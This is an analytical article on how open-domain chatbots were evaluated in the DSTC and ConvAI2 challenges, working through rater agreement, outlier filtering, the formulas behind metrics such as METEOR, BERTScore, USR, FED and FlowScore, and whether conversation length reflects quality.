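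For overall impression, individual FED ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with the mean rating. With four ratings left per question, that implies a correlation between two raters of about 0.59 if the mean includes the rating being compared, and 0.76 if it doesn't. The ratings look sound in either case, although removing outliers inflated both values.

### Why averages can still separate systems

Weak agreement on single conversations doesn't make DSTC9's ranking worthless, because the quirks of particular conversations and raters mostly cancel over hundreds of ratings.

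DSTC9 had 200 conversations per system with three ratings each, or 600 ratings. If one rating has standard deviation σ, and two ratings of the same conversation correlate at r, the variance of a system's average is

σ²(1 + 2r)/600

Smith and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.3 for similar scores, so 1 is a reasonable guess for σ. The standard error of the gap between two systems is then 0.06 if r is 0 and 0.08 if r is 0.5. The best and worst systems in the interactive sub-task were 0.55 points apart, which is more than six standard errors in either case. The first and third were only 0.07 apart, which could easily be due to chance.

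In the static sub-task, with 100 replies per system, the same assumptions give a standard error of 0.08 to 0.12. The submission in 20th place was only 0.13 points behind the winner, so the order of the top 20 is mostly uncertain.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a few workers did much of the rating, their habits would affect many scores at once and the true uncertainty would be larger. As with metrics, averaging can't remove a bias that raters share, such as a preference for long replies.

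The best metric that Yeh and colleagues tested agreed with human ratings much more closely on DSTC9's systems than on its single conversations. Noisy ratings may be one reason, but the metric could also be poor at judging single conversations.

### Choosing the raters

*Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for English, the DSTC11 organisers accepted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 97 per cent. They paid about $15 an hour and added attention checks. They also restricted the work to a pool of people they already used for language evaluation. According to a footnote, agreement was "near random" without this pool.

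This is a strong reason to doubt the usual filters. Mehri and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk and do not mention a selected pool of workers, which makes the pessimistic interpretation of their 0.57 more plausible.

Training is another way to improve agreement among raters. For Chinese, DSTC11 trained six professional annotators, whose ratings correlated at 0.79 on average for adequacy and 0.67 for fluency. The annotation took a month and cost about $6,194. *USR* (2020), an earlier dialogue-metric paper, used six dialogue researchers, who each rated replies to five openings and then discussed the results before the main round. Their agreement on overall quality was 0.72 on one dataset and 0.66 on another. Discussion helps raters apply the same standard, but chatbot users may care about other things.

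Organisers can also discard ratings after collecting them. In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) started with 3,600 ratings, four per reply, which had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.431. They removed outliers, roughly one per reply, and alpha rose to 0.815. DSTC10 followed their procedure for its new test data, also with four raters per reply. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* reports an alpha of 0.688 after filtering but does not give the alpha before filtering.

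*EmoTwiCS* (2023) summarises Krippendorff's guidelines, under which researchers can rely on values above 0.800 but can draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. DSTC10 would just reach the tentative range, but the thresholds apply only if nobody has removed the ratings that disagree.

Dropping outlying answers can make even random ratings appear to agree. Suppose four raters answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, and the organisers then drop one answer per item, from the minority if there is one. Of the 16 equally likely outcomes, 10 leave three identical answers and 6 leave two against one. Any two of the remaining answers match 75 per cent of the time instead of 50, and alpha rises from 0 to about 0.5, although the answers still contain no information. DSTC10's figure of 0.688 therefore overstates how well its raters agreed. The example doesn't show that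 they were guessing, because real ratings on a five-point scale behave differently in detail.

The FED study's rule was just as severe. It removed the rating furthest from the mean if the distance was more than half a standard deviation. Unless all five ratings are the same, the furthest one is always more than that distance away, so the rule dropped a rating whenever the workers disagreed.

Some researchers object to treating disagreement between raters as error. *DCH-2* (2021), a collection of customer-service conversations, has 19 or 20 raters for each conversation and keeps all their answers, on the grounds that people hold different opinions about the same exchange. An average of 3 out of 5 can come from raters who all found a conversation mediocre, or from raters split between 1 and 5. With three raters per conversation, as at DSTC9, organisers can hardly tell whether opinions really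 differed or one rater was careless.

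## How the automatic metrics compute a score

The metrics in these tracks range from counting shared words to prompting a large language model. A sample exchange that Dinan and colleagues print from Persona-Chat, the dataset behind ConvAI2, can illustrate most of them. A speaker whose character has four children mentions watching television with them, and the partner asks, "How old are your children?" The speaker's recorded answer will be the reference: "I have four that range in age from 10 to 21. You?"

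Suppose three systems answer the same question. One replies, "I have four. The oldest is 21." Another replies, "I have four cats aged from 10 to 21." The third replies, "All grown up, thank goodness!" Most people would accept the first and third replies and find the one about cats absurd.

| Metric | What it scores | Needs a reference | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | A reply | Yes | ConvAI2 |
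| Perplexity, hits@1/20 | The model inside the system | Yes | ConvAI2 |
| METEOR, BERTScore | A reply | Yes | DSTC9, static part |
| USR | A reply | No | DSTC9, static part |
| FED | A reply or a conversation | No | Tests on DSTC9 conversations |
| FlowScore | A conversation | No | Tests on DSTC9 conversations |
| Deep AM-FM | A reply | Not in the tracks' version | Baseline at DSTC10 and DSTC11 |
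| DynaEval | A reply or a conversation | No | Entries at DSTC10 |
| Language-model judge | A reply or a conversation | No | Baseline at DSTC12 |

### Shared words: F1 and METEOR

F1 combines precision (p), the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, and recall (r), the share of the reference's words that also occur in the reply.

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

If we ignore capitals and punctuation, the reply about the oldest child has seven words, and four of them (I, have, four, 21) occur in the 12-word reference. Precision is therefore 4/7, recall is 4/12 and F1 is 0.42.

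METEOR also starts from single words, but it lets a word match another form of itself or a synonym, so "aged" matches "age". In the original version, which Banerjee and Lavie published in 2005, recall has nine times the weight of precision, and scattered matches lower the score:

METEOR = 10pr / (r + 9p) × (1 − 0.5 × (c/m)³)

Here m is the number of matched words and c is the number of unbroken runs they form. The cat reply has eight matches in two runs, "I have four" and "aged from 10 to 21".

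| Reply | F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| "I have four. The oldest is 21." | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| "I have four cats aged from 10 to 21." | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| "All grown up, thank goodness!" | 0 | 0 |

Both metrics score the absurd reply highest. Neither uses the partner's question, which was about children. F1 also ignores word order, and a fixed string of common words can score well on it.

METEOR matches synonyms, but this does not always help it recognize a paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". METEOR scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the latter means nearly the same as the reference.

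The METEOR scores of the 33 static entries at DSTC9 ranged from 3.27 to 16.00, on a scale that appears to run to 100. Even the highest-scoring entry shared little wording with the recorded replies.

### Perplexity and hits@1/20

Perplexity measures how well the language model inside a dialogue system predicts the human reply. The model receives the conversation so far and gives a probability to each word of the reference in turn. The standard formula is

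perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log p(wᵢ | everything before wᵢ))

where m is the number of words and log is the natural logarithm. If a model gave the first three words of the reference, "I have four", probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them would be 4. That is the same as choosing evenly among four words each time. Lower is better.

The ConvAI2 paper gives the formula for perplexity as (1/m) × Σ log p(wᵢ), which omits the exponential and the minus sign. That expression can't be above zero, but the leaderboard lists perplexities from 16.28 to 66.47, so the organisers must have used the standard formula. The printed formula would give −2.79 instead of the winner's 16.28.

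Perplexity is computed from the probability a model gives to the human reply, so a model can score well and still write dull replies of its own. Perplexities are also hard to compare when models split text into different units, because shorter pieces are usually easier to predict. To compute perplexity, organisers need access to the model's probabilities. Yeh and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they had only the replies, not the models that wrote them.

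Some researchers instead use an outside model to compute the perplexity of the system's reply. In *Conversations Are Not Flat*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit exchanges, and averaged the perplexity of a chatbot's utterances over each conversation. Stock phrases tend to score well because they are easy to predict.

*Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) describes perplexity as a measure of fluency that disregards the context, which is true only if the model receives the utterance alone. Li and colleagues also gave DialoGPT the preceding conversation, so a fluent reply on the wrong subject could still get a poor score.

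For hits@1/20, the system receives a conversation and scores each of 20 candidate replies, rather than writing its own. One candidate is the human reply, and the other 19 come from elsewhere in the dataset.

hits@1/20 = openings where the human reply comes first / all openings

Guessing would score 5 per cent, and the best ConvAI2 entry scored 80.7 per cent. Random distractors make the task fairly easy. After a question about children's ages, for example, a system can reject most of them on subject alone. A distractor may occasionally be a good reply too, but choosing it still counts as an error.

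Dinan and colleagues made the test harder by adding the partner's last message to the candidates. In the example, the added candidate would be "How old are your children?", which is clearly the wrong reply. Most systems' scores fell, probably because the systems had been choosing candidates that shared words with the last message. Choosing this way raises scores on the ordinary test, since real replies often share words with the message they answer.

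### Matching word vectors: BERTScore

BERTScore also compares a response with a reference, but doesn't require them to use the same words. It uses BERT, a language model, to turn each word (or piece of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

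To keep the example small, cut the reference to "I have four" and the reply to "Four kids". The similarities below are invented.

| | Reply: four | Reply: kids | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: I | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reference: have | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reference: four | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Best match | 0.9 | 0.6 | |

Recall averages the best match score for each word in the reference, (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. Precision does the same for the words in the reply, (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. The F1 formula combines the two into 0.67. *USR* describes BERTScore as the recall, while Yeh and colleagues describe it as the F1.

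An optional step gives rare words more weight. The weight is minus the natural logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the word. A word found in half of them gets 0.69, and a word found in one in a thousand gets 6.9.

Raw scores lie close together because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar vectors. At DSTC9 they ranged only from 82.27 to 87.58 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling each score R to (R − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for a million pairs of random sentences. If b were 0.80, the DSTC9 range would become 11 to 38. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but no more accurate, since the order of the systems stays the same.

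BERTScore would probably give "All grown up" some credit where F1 gives none. It would probably also score the cat reply highly, since nearly every word in it has a close match in the reference. Matching words by meaning instead of spelling doesn't help when a good reply has a different meaning from the reference.

### USR: three trained models and a weighted sum

USR uses three models instead of a reference. All three start from a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that was trained further on conversations from the relevant dataset, such as Topical-Chat.

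The first model estimates how natural the reply is. It hides one word of the reply at a time, predicts that word from everything before and after it, and records the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real word. The metric adds up these logarithms. The paper puts a minus sign in front of the sum, which would give unlikely replies higher scores. The sign is probably a misprint, since the paper also reports positive correlations with human ratings. Adding up the logarithms also tends to give longer replies lower scores. If each word contributes −2, a 5-word reply gets −10 and a 12-word reply gets −24.

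The second model estimates whether the reply fits. It was trained on real and randomly drawn replies. Given the conversation, the fact that the speaker should use and the reply, it outputs the probability that the reply is real rather than random. A phrase like "That's nice" appears in both groups, so the model should give it about 0.5. The researchers therefore also use this probability to measure how interesting a reply is.

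The third model does the same job but sees only the fact and the reply. In the example, the fact would be that the speaker has four children. The cat reply might well pass both checks, because the models learned to reject only random lines, and a reply that mentions four of something and gives their ages looks far more suitable than a random line.

USR then combines the scores in a regression, a weighted sum:

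USR = constant + Σ (weight of a quality × score for that quality)

On Topical-Chat, three models score five qualities of a response. The first scores whether it is understandable and natural, the second whether it keeps to the context and is interesting, and the third whether it uses knowledge. The weights come from a regression fitted to human ratings, which predicts the overall rating from the ratings of the five qualities. The models' scores then replace the human ratings as the regression's inputs.

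The paper's description of USR as unsupervised is only partly right. None of the three models was trained on quality ratings, but the weights were fitted to them. For each quality, the researchers also picked the model that correlated best with human ratings, and on Persona-Chat the second model supplied four of the five scores. They tested USR on the same ratings, so its published correlations may be somewhat too high.

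USR gives low scores to replies unlike those in its training data, even when people like them. Several DSTC9 teams had not trained their systems on Topical-Chat, and Mehri and colleagues think this partly explains the automatic scores. Two entries with human scores of 4.179 and 4.177 had USR scores of 2.60 and 4.98. The USR paper also warns that if a system that selects ready-made replies resembles USR's second and third models, it may pick exactly the replies those models score highly. The paper recommends USR for tuning a system and advises against using it to claim that one method is better than another.

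### FED: guessing what the user would say next

FED is based on the idea that a listener's next remark reveals something about what came before. For example, people are more likely to say they are bored after a dull reply. FED uses DialoGPT to calculate how likely certain remarks would be, so it doesn't need a real one.

Mehri and Eskenazi wrote short follow-ups for each of 18 qualities, the same ones as in the DSTC9 questionnaires: eight for single replies and ten for whole conversations. Some follow-ups are positive, such as "Wow! Very interesting." Others are negative, such as "That's really boring". For a context c and a reply r, the score for one quality is

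score = Σ D(c + r, positive follow-up) − Σ D(c + r, negative follow-up)

where D is the logarithm of the probability that DialoGPT would produce the follow-up at that point. For whole conversations, the conversation itself takes the place of c + r. The table works through the score for "interesting" with invented values of D and one follow-up of each kind.

| Follow-up | After "The oldest is 21." | After "The oldest joined a circus." |
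|---|---|---|
| "Wow! Very interesting." | −14 | −11 |
| "That's really boring" | −13 | −15 |
| Score | −14 − (−13) = −1 | −11 − (−15) = 4 |

In the second column, DialoGPT assigns the positive remark about 55 times the probability of the negative one (e⁴ ≈ 55). In the first, it assigns the negative remark nearly three times the probability of the positive one. DialoGPT needs no further training or human ratings to do this, except that Mehri and Eskenazi adjusted the follow-ups slightly using ten of the conversations in the FED dataset.

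For most of the eight single-reply qualities, DialoGPT receives only the reply. For example, the input for scoring whether "I have four. The oldest is 21." is interesting or specific would not include the earlier question about children. DialoGPT receives the whole conversation for relevance, correctness and all ten conversation qualities.

Each quality has between zero and four positive follow-ups and between one and four negative ones. According to Mehri and Eskenazi, the negative ones are more useful because people complain when a reply is irrelevant but rarely praise one for being relevant.

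Unequal numbers of positive and negative follow-ups can distort the score. If an unusual context makes every short remark less likely and lowers each D by 1, the changes cancel when a quality has one positive and one negative follow-up. When it has no positive and four negative follow-ups, the score rises by 4 although nothing has improved. A reply so strange that DialoGPT expects no ordinary remark after it could therefore get a good score on some qualities.

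FED scores a reply on eight qualities and a conversation on ten, then averages those scores to get an overall score. It doesn't put the scores on a common scale before averaging, so qualities whose scores vary more have more influence on the ranking, though they may vary more only because they have more follow-ups. USR, by contrast, takes its weights from human ratings.

FED works better for interest and engagement than for consistency or understandability, which Mehri and Eskenazi attribute to DialoGPT's training on Reddit. Posts there vary a lot in how interesting they are, and readers comment on it. But most posts are understandable, and nobody expects one speaker to stay consistent in a thread with many people. For FED to catch the problem in the cat example, its follow-ups would have to include a remark like "But I asked about your children", and DialoGPT would have to assign that remark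 a high probability.

Automatic metrics can give conversations between people low scores. Li and colleagues ran FED on the 11 DSTC9 chatbots and on 200 conversations between people from another dataset. The chatbots' averages ranged from 3.608 to 4.988, while the conversations between people averaged 3.468. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two sets of conversations may differ in length and subject. Still, a metric that scores people below every chatbot is a poor guide for making chatbots more like people.

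Developers could also exploit FED. Mehri and Eskenazi warn that a system might learn to produce replies that invite follow-ups that raise its score. For example, a chatbot that ended every message with "Isn't that fascinating?" would make praise a more likely follow-up, even if its messages were dull.

### Deep AM-FM, DynaEval and FlowScore

Deep AM-FM averages two scores, one for adequacy (AM) and one for fluency (FM). Originally, both scores compare the reply with a reference: AM compares their meaning, and FM compares how probable they are according to a language model. *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* describes a version without references, which DSTC10 used as its baseline. In this version, AM is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the reply and the sentence just before it. FM measures how probable the reply is given the conversation so far,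 according to the language model GPT-2. For DSTC11, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues replaced the language models used for both scores with multilingual ones so that the metric would also work in Spanish and Chinese.

The final score is described as the plain mean of AM and the conditional probability of the reply. The software presumably rescales that probability, which would otherwise be too small to noticeably affect the mean. If each word has a probability of 0.1, for example, a ten-word reply has a probability of one in ten billion.

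A system that repeats its partner's last sentence word for word gets the highest possible AM score, a cosine of 1. In the example, answering "How old are your children?" with the same question would score higher on AM than any real answer. FM may not correct this flaw, because language models often assign high probability to repeated text. AM also compares the reply only with the previous sentence, so a reply can contradict anything said earlier without lowering its AM score.

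*DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) scores a whole conversation. It turns each utterance into a vector and connects it to its neighbours in a network. The type of connection records who is speaking and which utterance came first. The model updates each vector using the ones connected to it, averages the updated vectors, and converts the result into a single score.

It learns from pairs that consist of a real conversation and a damaged copy. To make the copy, the researchers either replace one utterance with a line from another conversation or shuffle one speaker's lines and leave the other's in order. The training penalty for each pair is

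max(0, 1 − (score of real conversation − score of damaged copy))

so the model has to score the real one at least 1 point higher to avoid a penalty. With scores of 2.0 and 1.4, the penalty is 0.4. On new pairs, DynaEval identified the real conversation between 85 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

Spotting a line from the wrong conversation is much easier than telling a good chatbot from a fairly good one. The damaged copies also contain only sentences people wrote, so DynaEval's training data has no bad grammar. That fits its weak results on fluency, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model working with whole utterances rather than words.

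FlowScore measures how predictably each chatbot message changes the conversation. Li and colleagues trained a model called DialoFlow on Reddit comments to summarise the conversation so far as a vector and to predict how the next utterance will move it. After the chatbot has spoken, the metric compares the predicted movement with the actual one:

s = cosine of the two movements × (shorter length / longer length)

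FlowScore = 2^(−(1/M) × Σ log₂((s + 1)/2))

M is the number of chatbot messages. The second formula has the same form as perplexity, and a lower score is better. If every message had a cosine of 0.8 and a length ratio of 0.75, s would be 0.6 and the FlowScore would be 1/0.8 = 1.25. A perfectly predictable chatbot would score 1. The DSTC9 chatbots scored from 1.396 to 1.466.

FlowScore treats predictable responses as human-like because DialoFlow learned to predict conversations from human dialogue. A change of subject, whether witty or senseless, can therefore get a worse score if it moves the conversation in an unexpected direction. FlowScore doesn't penalize a false statement if it moves the conversation about as far, and in the same direction, as the true one would have.

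### Asking a language model for a score

A language-model judge replaces all this machinery with written instructions. For the DSTC12 baseline, Mendonça and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their prompt has five parts:

1. A role: the model is an impartial evaluator.
2. The ten qualities, with a sentence on each. For relevance, the model should check whether all the chatbot's responses are relevant to what came before.
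3. Rules for scoring: consider only the chatbot's messages, give each quality a score from 1 to 5, and add no comments.
4. The conversation.
5. The output format, JSON, which pairs each quality with its score so that a program can read the result.

One DSTC12 team's prompt also explained what each score level means. At DSTC11, a team prompted OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for each quality and combined its answers with scores from trained models, using weights learned from part of the development set. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, has prompt templates for yes-or-no or numerical scores and can prompt the judge to give reasons.

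A judge can in principle catch the cat reply, because it reads the question and needs no reference. But its scores are coarse. If it answers in whole numbers, at least 24 of DSTC12's 120 test conversations must share the same score on any given quality, and the metric can't rank those against each other. Judges also have biases, possibly including one toward certain styles of writing.

The wording of the prompt can make the judge's scores differ from human scores even without bias. The DSTC12 prompt defines skill and talent in almost the same words, as competence or talent in the subject with accurate and relevant information. The students who provided the human scores were only asked whether the chatbot seemed skilled or talented. For curiosity, the students rated how much the chatbot had tried to get to know them, while the judge was asked whether it explored the topic further or encouraged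 deeper discussion. If a chatbot asked searching questions about the rental market but none about the student, the judge could correctly give it a 5 and the student a 1.

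## What the DSTC9 track found about metrics and conversation length

In the static half of the track, Mehri and colleagues compared three metrics with human scores across 33 entries. The system-level Spearman correlations were 0.35 for USR, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.22 for BERTScore, and only USR's was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They conclude that teams need repeated human evaluation while they develop a system.

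Two competing teams described their entries, Baidu in Bao, Chen and colleagues (2021), *A Unified Pre-training Framework for Conversational AI*, and WeChat in Li, Li and colleagues (2021), *WeChat AI & ICT's Submission for DSTC9 Interactive Dialogue Evaluation Track*. Matching their scores with the organisers' table identifies five of the ten entries below. Each entry's number is its place in the human ranking.

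| Entry | Team and method | METEOR | BERTScore | USR | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baidu, without the supplied facts | 9.06 | 84.91 | 4.26 | 4.281 |
| 2 | Baidu, with the supplied facts | 13.11 | 86.17 | 4.59 | 4.280 |
| 3 | WeChat, system built for open chat | 6.83 | 84.36 | 3.86 | 4.280 |
| 11 | WeChat, replies chosen with METEOR | 16.00 | 87.38 | 4.51 | 4.206 |
| 13 | Unidentified | 13.50 | 86.49 | 4.98 | 4.177 |
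| 23 | WeChat, replies chosen with BERTScore | 14.71 | 87.58 | 4.34 | 4.130 |
| 28 | Unidentified | 5.49 | 83.89 | 1.71 | 4.089 |
| 29 | Unidentified | 4.88 | 83.64 | 1.40 | 4.086 |
| 32 | Unidentified | 4.63 | 83.12 | 1.67 | 3.925 |
| 33 | Unidentified | 3.27 | 82.27 | 1.35 | 3.883 |

The organisers declared the first three entries tied because a t-test found no significant difference between them.

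### Good replies that don't resemble the dataset

Mehri and colleagues attribute the weak correlations partly to entries that teams had not tuned on Topical-Chat. People liked these entries' replies, but the metrics gave them low scores.

WeChat's three entries support this explanation. For two of them, the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on Topical-Chat and generated 60 candidate replies to each opening. For one entry, it submitted the candidate with the highest average METEOR score against the other 59, and for the other it did the same with BERTScore. A candidate that resembles the rest is also likely to resemble the human reply, and each entry came first of all 33 on the metric used to select its replies. Human raters ranked the METEOR entry 11th and the BERTScore entry joint 22nd.

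The team's third entry was the system it had built for the interactive half of the track and trained on other conversations. (The organisers' paper says that this entry used the method with 60 candidates, but the scores in the team's own paper contradict this.) The entry tied for first place in the human ratings, although its METEOR score was the fifth lowest. The metrics scored the team's other two entries much higher, but the human ratings clearly showed no such gap. People rated the third entry 0.07 and 0.15 points above the other two, which may be too little to reflect a real preference.

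In Baidu's pair, using the supplied facts raised METEOR from 9.06 to 13.11 and left the human score unchanged. In one example, the fact was that Taylor Swift had accidentally released eight seconds of white noise and topped a Canadian chart. In the recorded reply, a human told this story. Baidu's system asked about Swift's white noise when it used the fact, and otherwise asked whether the other speaker listened to music on their phone. Both questions are reasonable, but only the first shares distinctive words with the recorded reply.

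The three metrics did match human judgments on some weak entries. All three gave their four lowest scores to entries 28, 29, 32 and 33. Without those four, USR's correlation with human scores falls to 0.07, and the correlations for METEOR and BERTScore become slightly negative. A team could therefore have used the metrics to tell that its system was among the worst, but not to choose between two ordinary systems. The low correlations are partly due to the human scores, which were so close together for the other 29 entries that chance decided much of their order.

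### How the leading systems chose their replies

Baidu's system, PLATO-2, learned from 684 million pairs of contexts and replies on Reddit. In a first stage, it learned to write one typical reply to each context, which tends to produce dull answers. In a second stage, the researchers added a hidden variable, z, with a fixed number of possible values. The model writes a different candidate reply, r(z), for each value, which lets it cover several good ways to continue. A separate evaluation model, trained to tell real replies from random ones, then picks the candidate it considers most likely to be real, given the context c:

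chosen reply = the r(z) with the highest p(real | c, r(z))

Bao and colleagues decided against simply choosing the most probable reply because, they explain, that method favours common, general answers. Another standard method, which scores a reply by how well it predicts the context, favours replies that repeat the context's words.

The evaluation model does nearly the same job as the part of USR that judges whether a reply fits, which could have inflated Baidu's USR scores. But any advantage was small, because Baidu's entries ranked only ninth and joint 19th on USR.

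WeChat's interactive system took candidates from two models, the public version of PLATO-2 and one of its own, and filtered them in four steps:

1. Remove candidates that contain abusive words.
2. Keep the ten that PLATO-2's evaluation model scores highest.
3. Remove any that contradict the earlier conversation, using a model trained to detect contradictions.
4. Choose the one that DialogRPT, a model trained on Reddit users' reactions to comments, scores highest.

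Li and colleagues needed both scoring models because PLATO-2 gave its top ten replies almost identical scores, while DialogRPT sometimes gave the highest score to replies that didn't follow from the conversation.

Mehri and colleagues report that the top three systems all used a model to rank or filter candidates, and they take this as a sign that a more elaborate pipeline makes a system more robust. This is plausible, but the track can't test it because the leading systems also differed from the others in size and training data. Neither team's paper gives human ratings for its system without the ranking or filtering step.

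### The interactive results

People talked to nine submitted systems and two baselines. The baselines were DialoGPT tuned on Topical-Chat, and a smaller model that looked up facts from Topical-Chat during the conversation.

| System | Average turns | FED | FED rank | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baidu) | 12.44 | 4.97 | 1 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 13.47 | 4.79 | 3 | 4.14 |
| 3 (WeChat) | 8.89 | 4.61 | 7 | 4.08 |
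| 4 | 9.36 | 4.68 | 5 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 9.82 | 4.53 | 8 | 3.93 |
| 6 (DialoGPT baseline) | 8.75 | 4.72 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 7 | 8.51 | 4.41 | 9 | 3.85 |
| 8 | 7.67 | 4.30 | 10 | 3.85 |
| 9 | 6.53 | 4.64 | 6 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 7.35 | 4.80 | 2 | 3.69 |
| 11 (fact-using baseline) | 5.80 | 3.69 | 11 | 3.60 |

Mehri and colleagues attribute system 2 to Baidu as well, but Bao and colleagues list only the winner as PLATO-2. The top two systems were also close on individual qualities. Raters found system 2 slightly more coherent, more consistent and better at recovering from errors. System 1 did better on the other seven qualities, with its largest lead on topic depth.

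FED's system-level Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.49. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 13 per cent of the time if FED and human scores were unrelated. Mehri and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that FED "correctly predicts the top two systems". System 10 has the second-highest FED score, 4.80 to system 2's 4.79, but human raters scored only one system lower. This error accounts for more than half of the total squared rank difference in the Spearman formula.

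Li and colleagues suspect that FED is biased towards the DialoGPT baseline because FED uses DialoGPT. The baseline did score higher on FED than their own system, although people rated their system 0.21 points higher. But the baseline ranked only two places higher on FED than in the human ratings, while system 10 ranked eight places higher, so this is weak evidence of bias.

The organisers also say that scores varied much more in the interactive half than in the static half, and conclude that interactive evaluation is a better test of what a system can do. The claim about variation is fair, since the standard deviation of the systems' scores was about 0.18 in the interactive half and 0.09 in the static half. The ranges from best to worst were closer, at 0.55 and 0.40 points, but they are a poor comparison because the static half had three times as many entries and a larger group is more likely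 to include an extreme score.

The conclusion is harder to defend because the two halves had different entrants and different questionnaires. Including bad systems widens the spread of scores in any test. Baidu's and WeChat's chat systems appeared in both halves, and neither half clearly separated them. They tied in the static half and finished 0.07 points apart in the interactive half.

### Do people stay longer with better systems?

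The average number of turns predicted the interactive ranking far better than FED did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. The two leading systems had much longer conversations than the rest, but the correlation is still 0.91 without them.

Mehri and colleagues argue that this is to be expected with unpaid users, who can leave as soon as they lose interest. If that is why conversations ended, length measures quality without raters or reference replies.

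The organisers cite the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams build chatbots for the public to talk to through Alexa devices. Amazon assigns each user a random chatbot and afterwards asks how they feel about talking to it again, on a scale from 1 to 5. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri et al., 2018) reports a correlation of 0.81 between a chatbot's median conversation time and its average user rating in the first competition. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's report on the same competition, says the three finalists' average rating rose from 2.77 to 3.45 while their median conversation time grew by 14 per cent.

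Length looks much less useful for single conversations. Three teams calculated its correlation with users' ratings of their own chatbot.

| Chatbot | Period | Rated conversations | Correlation of length and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alana | 2017 | Over 100,000 | 0.11 |
| Sounding Board | Late 2017 | About 69,000 | 0.14 |
| Athena | 2021 | About 32,000 | 0.13 |

The figures come from Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*; Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), *Sounding Board*; and Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021), *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*. They are very similar for three different chatbots. A correlation of 0.14 means length accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. Even so, *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) calls the number of turns a strong baseline, because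 no other measure that works without a trained model had done better.

Length therefore behaves like the automatic metrics that rank systems well but single replies badly. Users differ in how much time they have to chat, but these differences mostly cancel out in a chatbot's average conversation length. DSTC9 reported the 0.94 correlation only across systems, so it is not evidence that the longer of two conversations with the same system was better.

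Some researchers want to train chatbots on length anyway, because every conversation has a length and many users leave no rating. Shalyminov and colleagues trained a model to choose between candidate replies, using either the rating or the length of the conversation each reply came from. They then tested whether it chose a reply that a user had praised over a randomly drawn one. With equal amounts of data, the version trained on ratings chose the praised reply 84.7 per cent of the time, and the version trained on length did so 82.4 per cent of the time. With up to twice as much data, the length version reached 87 per cent. Training on length therefore has a practical advantage, although random replies are easy to reject.

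Walker and colleagues also favour length as a training target because their models could predict 86.5 per cent of its variation, but only 13.6 per cent of the variation in ratings. This is a weaker argument, because a target can be easy to predict, and therefore convenient, without being a better measure of whether people enjoyed the conversation.

### Which conversations the average includes

The average lengths in the table seem to cover all the conversations, including those under four turns, which the raters never saw.

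The full set had 41,640 turns in 4,651 conversations, an average of 8.95. This matches the mean of the 11 figures in the table, 8.96. The 2,960 longer conversations had 38,488 turns, an average of 13.0. Yeh and colleagues give an average of 27.2 messages, or 13.6 turns, for the 2,200 rated conversations, so the rated conversations were the longer ones.

This changes what the 0.94 might mean. The excluded conversations averaged only 1.9 turns. Suppose two systems both average 13 turns with users who get past the third turn, but one keeps 80 per cent of its users that long and the other keeps 50 per cent. Their overall averages would be about 10.8 and 7.4 turns. That difference is nearly half of the gap between the longest and shortest averages in the table, and it could come entirely from the systems' first few messages.

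Early departures may still reflect quality, since a visitor who gets a silly answer to "hello" has a good reason to leave. But some people leave for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, Alexa users often start a chatbot by accident, which is partly why Fang and colleagues excluded conversations of fewer than three turns. DSTC9's organisers could have separated the two effects by publishing, for each system, the share of visitors who reached the fourth turn and the average length after that.

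Length may also have raised the raters' scores directly, because a longer conversation gives them more chances to notice depth and variety. The correlation would then partly reflect how people judge transcripts rather than how much the visitors enjoyed themselves.

### Long conversations with unhappy users

Misunderstandings can lengthen a conversation because the user has to repeat or correct something. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledged this but judged the effect negligible after looking at a random sample of Alexa Prize conversations, whose size they don't give. They also recruited more than 2,000 users to rate conversations for engagement, so they did not rely on length alone.

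Shalyminov and colleagues found that some of the longest conversations in their data consisted of users repeating themselves. They removed the longest 5 per cent before training, along with conversations of fewer than three turns. Their good result with length therefore depended on first discarding the cases in which length was most misleading. They also found that longer conversations contained more turns with positive feedback (a correlation of 0.67) and more with negative feedback (0.49). Both counts would rise with length even if users' mood never changed, because there are more turns to count.

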